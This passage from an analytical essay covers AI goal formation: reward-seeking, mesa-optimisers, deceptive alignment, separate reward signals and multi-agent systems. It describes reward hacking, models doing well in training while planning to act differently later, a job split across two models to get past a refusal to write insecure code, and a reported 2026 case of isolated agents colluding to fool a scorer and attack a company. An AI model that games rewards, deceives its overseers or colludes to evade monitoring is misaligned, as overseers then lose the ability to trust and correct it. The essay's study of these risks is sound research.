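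Some theorems show that certain learning methods end up maximising reward, but they typically assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. A real robot that did this would soon damage itself, for example by falling down stairs. Turner also limits the argument to methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust behaviour directly without a model of the world. A system that predicts the reward from each possible plan and picks the best one does, fairly literally, seek predicted reward. A simple training method could in principle produce a network that plans this way.

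Language models raise another difficulty, which Turner mentions but does not analyse. The robot starts with no concept of reward, so training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about reward and about AI systems that try to maximise it. If it sometimes reasons about how to please whatever scores it, and this works, further training could strengthen that reasoning.

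The limited evidence so far suggests that models rarely seek reward for its own sake. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic gave a model a series of increasingly serious opportunities to cheat, ending with a chance to rewrite its own reward. The model rewrote its reward in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. Reward hacking is much more common, but a model that writes a fake solution to a test may be trying to pass the test, please the user or obtain reward, and its behaviour would look the same in each case.

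Turner's argument also applies to parts, such as Klopf's neurons and the units in Barto's networks. Such a unit has a goal in the minimal sense only while it is learning. When the designer stops the learning, the unit keeps only the habits it has learned. So if we know that every part was given a general goal, we know something about how the system learns, but much less about what the finished system will pursue.

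### Systems that search for ways to serve a goal

The CoinRun agent might have had little more than a strong habit of moving right. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned instead with systems that search through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well by a standard represented inside the system. They call such a system an *optimiser*. Training is itself an optimiser, because it searches through possible weights. If it finds a network that is also an optimiser, they call that network a *mesa-optimiser*, from the Greek for "below".

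The definition concerns what happens inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very effectively, but the person who designed it did the searching. Most image classifiers are similar, since training made them accurate and they don't search for ways to be accurate.

A mesa-optimiser has its own objective, which training selected only because it led to good results. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors, all of which are red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. If the doors in a new building are blue, an agent that seeks red things will search its options for the best way to reach one, and may find ways that nobody would expect from a system acting out of habit. A mistaken goal could therefore be worse in a system that plans well.

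They were most worried about *deceptive alignment*. Suppose a system has a goal of its own and understands that training will change that goal if it scores badly. It could then do well in training to protect its goal, and behave differently afterwards. Good scores would no longer be evidence that the system has the right goal, and more training on the same measure might not reveal the problem.

This theory was mostly a set of possibilities when Hubinger and colleagues published it, and they wrote that the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers were very poorly understood. The CoinRun experiments don't confirm the theory, because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, an agent can pursue the wrong goal without any internal search. They also say that their experiments don't address mesa-optimisation.

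A mesa-optimiser can be made of parts that have no goals. The network as a whole carries out the search, as a chess program does, and its units can be as simple as logic gates. Hubinger and colleagues warn readers not to picture a mesa-optimiser as a smaller agent that has emerged inside the network. A designer who avoids giving goals to the parts could therefore still end up with a system that has an unintended goal of its own.

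### Parts trained on different signals

Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that one reward is enough. One objection is that different parts of a mind need to learn different things. For example, a young songbird has to learn to sing and also decide how much to practise. The part of its brain that controls singing should get more reward for a better song, while the part that allocates time should get more reward for practising when the song is worse, because practice is most useful then.

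If the quality of the song is *q*, between 0 and 1, the two rewards could be *q* and 1 − *q*. Broadcasting their sum to both parts would be useless, because it is always 1, however well the bird sings. Sending each part its own reward solves the problem, and songbirds' brains seem to do something similar.

Perception also needs its own learning signal, because training it on reward could teach it to miss unpleasant things. Suppose someone on a camping trip wakes to find a huge spider running towards them, and their brain then changes every connection in whatever way would have made the experience less unpleasant. They might learn to check the tent, but they might also learn not to recognise spiders. The parts that work out what is happening should therefore learn from whether they were right, and only the parts that choose actions should learn from reward.

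The same reasoning suggests a way to make AI systems more honest. Suppose a system designs solar panels and reports to its owner. If a single reward for better panels trains both activities, the reports may start to mislead the owner whenever that helps the project. A separate reward for clear and honest reports would remove this incentive from the reporting part. But the planning part might still do better if the owner believed something false, so it would have an incentive to get misleading information past the reporting part.

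This argument holds only if the parts have goals and at least one of them is quite capable. The planning part must be able to predict how the reporting part will react and find a way to influence it. Klopf's neurons could compete for excitation but not plan a deception. A small chess program inside a larger machine has a goal that the rest of the machine doesn't share, but this does no harm because the program can only play chess.

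One objection is that a good enough single reward would avoid the problem. If the system designed panels only to help its owner, it would report honestly for the same reason. Supporters of separate signals can accept this in principle, but they doubt that designers will ever specify the reward that precisely. Their evidence comes mainly from animals, and their case would be stronger with an experiment comparing the honesty of systems trained on a single reward with that of systems trained on separate signals.

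Timing may matter as much as the choice of rewards. Designers have to find and correct bad goals in the planning part before it becomes capable enough to defeat inspection. A person who inspects an AI system from outside faces the same difficulty as the honest reporting part, so keeping a single reward doesn't remove it.

### Reading a system's goal from its parts

If designers can't reliably infer a system's goal from its reward, they might try to infer it from the system's parts. For example, a robot is moving a box into storage and has to grip another object along the way. One of its routines generates plans for gripping things, and every plan starts with turning on the radio.

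Looking at the gripping routine alone doesn't show whether it is faulty. Turning on the radio wastes time if a higher routine is meant to produce plans with as few steps as possible, but if a higher routine is meant to provide music, the gripping routine is doing its job well, although nothing in it refers to music. To find out what a part is for, one has to look at what calls it and what happens to its output. One can then combine the jobs of the parts to estimate the goal of the whole.

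Inferring a system's goal from its program works best when the program has a clear structure and accurate labels. A variable called "goal" is a strong hint if the rest of the program uses it as one. In Hearsay-II, a reader could tell what the system was for from how the scheduler ranked the modules' suggestions. Even in a well-organised program, several goals may fit the same structure, and a trained network doesn't come with labels.

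The parts in this example have functions but needn't have goals, and giving them goals might not help much. In Chung's networks, every hidden unit sought larger outgoing weights, whether the network was balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. This goal was so general that someone who knew it would still not know what the network was doing. Specialised goals, like those of the modules in Hearsay-II, reveal much more about the whole system.

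### AI agents as parts

When the parts are AI agents, each may have a goal in the full sense, so the alignment question arises for each agent as well as for the whole system. Two agents that each serve their own user perfectly can still defect against each other, like the two units in the game described earlier. Hammond and colleagues conclude that alignment alone can't make systems of many agents safe, and that agents also need to be able to cooperate on behalf of the people they serve.

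A group may also have a goal that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues suggest attributing a goal to something whenever that helps predict its behaviour. By this standard, a termite colony has the goal of building a mound, even if no single termite does. They imagine moderation programs on a social network whose individual goals are only to increase activity or filter out unwanted posts, but which together shift users' political views. In early 2025 they knew of no real case among advanced AI agents, and called the discussion necessarily quite speculative.

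The clearest later case of agents coordinating without being assigned to occurred in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a security test. According to the report, the agents found a way to communicate and collaborated on ways to fool the automatic scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

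Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so each had its own reason to get around the scorer. In that respect the group's goal was grounded in the goals of its parts, as Klopf would have expected. But METR also found that some agents took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gain information for the others. A component that sought only its own score would not normally do this. The agents had somehow come to act partly for the group, although their developer had meant them to have no group.

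There was far too much material for people to read, so METR's investigators had to rely heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. Their account of what the agents did is probably more reliable than any conclusion about why the agents did it. The incident still shows that a designer can give every agent a separate, specialised task and get a system that pursues something else.

### Checking tasks, opposing parts and inspecting rewards

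Supporters of each design can point to a feature that should make it easier to control. With specialised tasks, people can check the result, and AlphaProof's success with Lean is good evidence of this. Even a crude check can help. In the film-review experiment, a line of code that rejected scores above 10 would have exposed the trick, though it would have missed a subtler one that changed a 6 to a 9.

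Checking the parts of a job separately is less reliable than checking the whole job, which matters for proposals like Drexler's bounded services. Hammond and colleagues describe research in which people tried to get AI models to write code with security holes. A capable model refused the harmful parts of the job, while a weaker model attempted them but lacked the skill for the rest. Each model alone succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. When the researchers divided the job between the two, they succeeded 43 percent of the time, even though the capable model received only requests that looked harmless.

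Giving the parts their own goals offers another kind of protection, because a designer can set the parts against one another. One agent might earn reward for catching another's mistakes. Competition has worked in small systems, such as the market of Chang and colleagues, but it stops working if the parts collude. Hammond and colleagues note that many proposals for supervising advanced AI depend on agents with opposed objectives, that collusion would immediately undermine these proposals, and that very few studies have tested how well they resist it.

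Drexler has argued that designers can prevent collusion fairly easily, for example by restricting how agents communicate and by giving them different objectives. In the July incident, the agents found a channel that OpenAI hadn't intended to provide, which suggests that communication can be hard to restrict. The incident provides little evidence about the second measure, because the agents weren't given opposing objectives. They had similar tasks and the same scorer, so they had every reason to help each other.

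The argument for a single reward is that people can inspect it more easily than thousands of separate ones. A designer with one reward doesn't have to check whether the parts' rewards conflict, or prove that they agree with the system's score, as a designer using difference rewards must. With many rewards, a mistake in any of them could lead the system to pursue a goal its designers didn't want.

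There seems to be little evidence that people who can read a system's reward can predict what the system will do in new situations. The reward in CoinRun was correct and could be checked in a few seconds, but checking it would not have shown anyone that the agent would run past the coin. Moving the coin in a few of the training levels helped far more, but a designer would only think to do this if they suspected that the agent might be learning something other than the reward.
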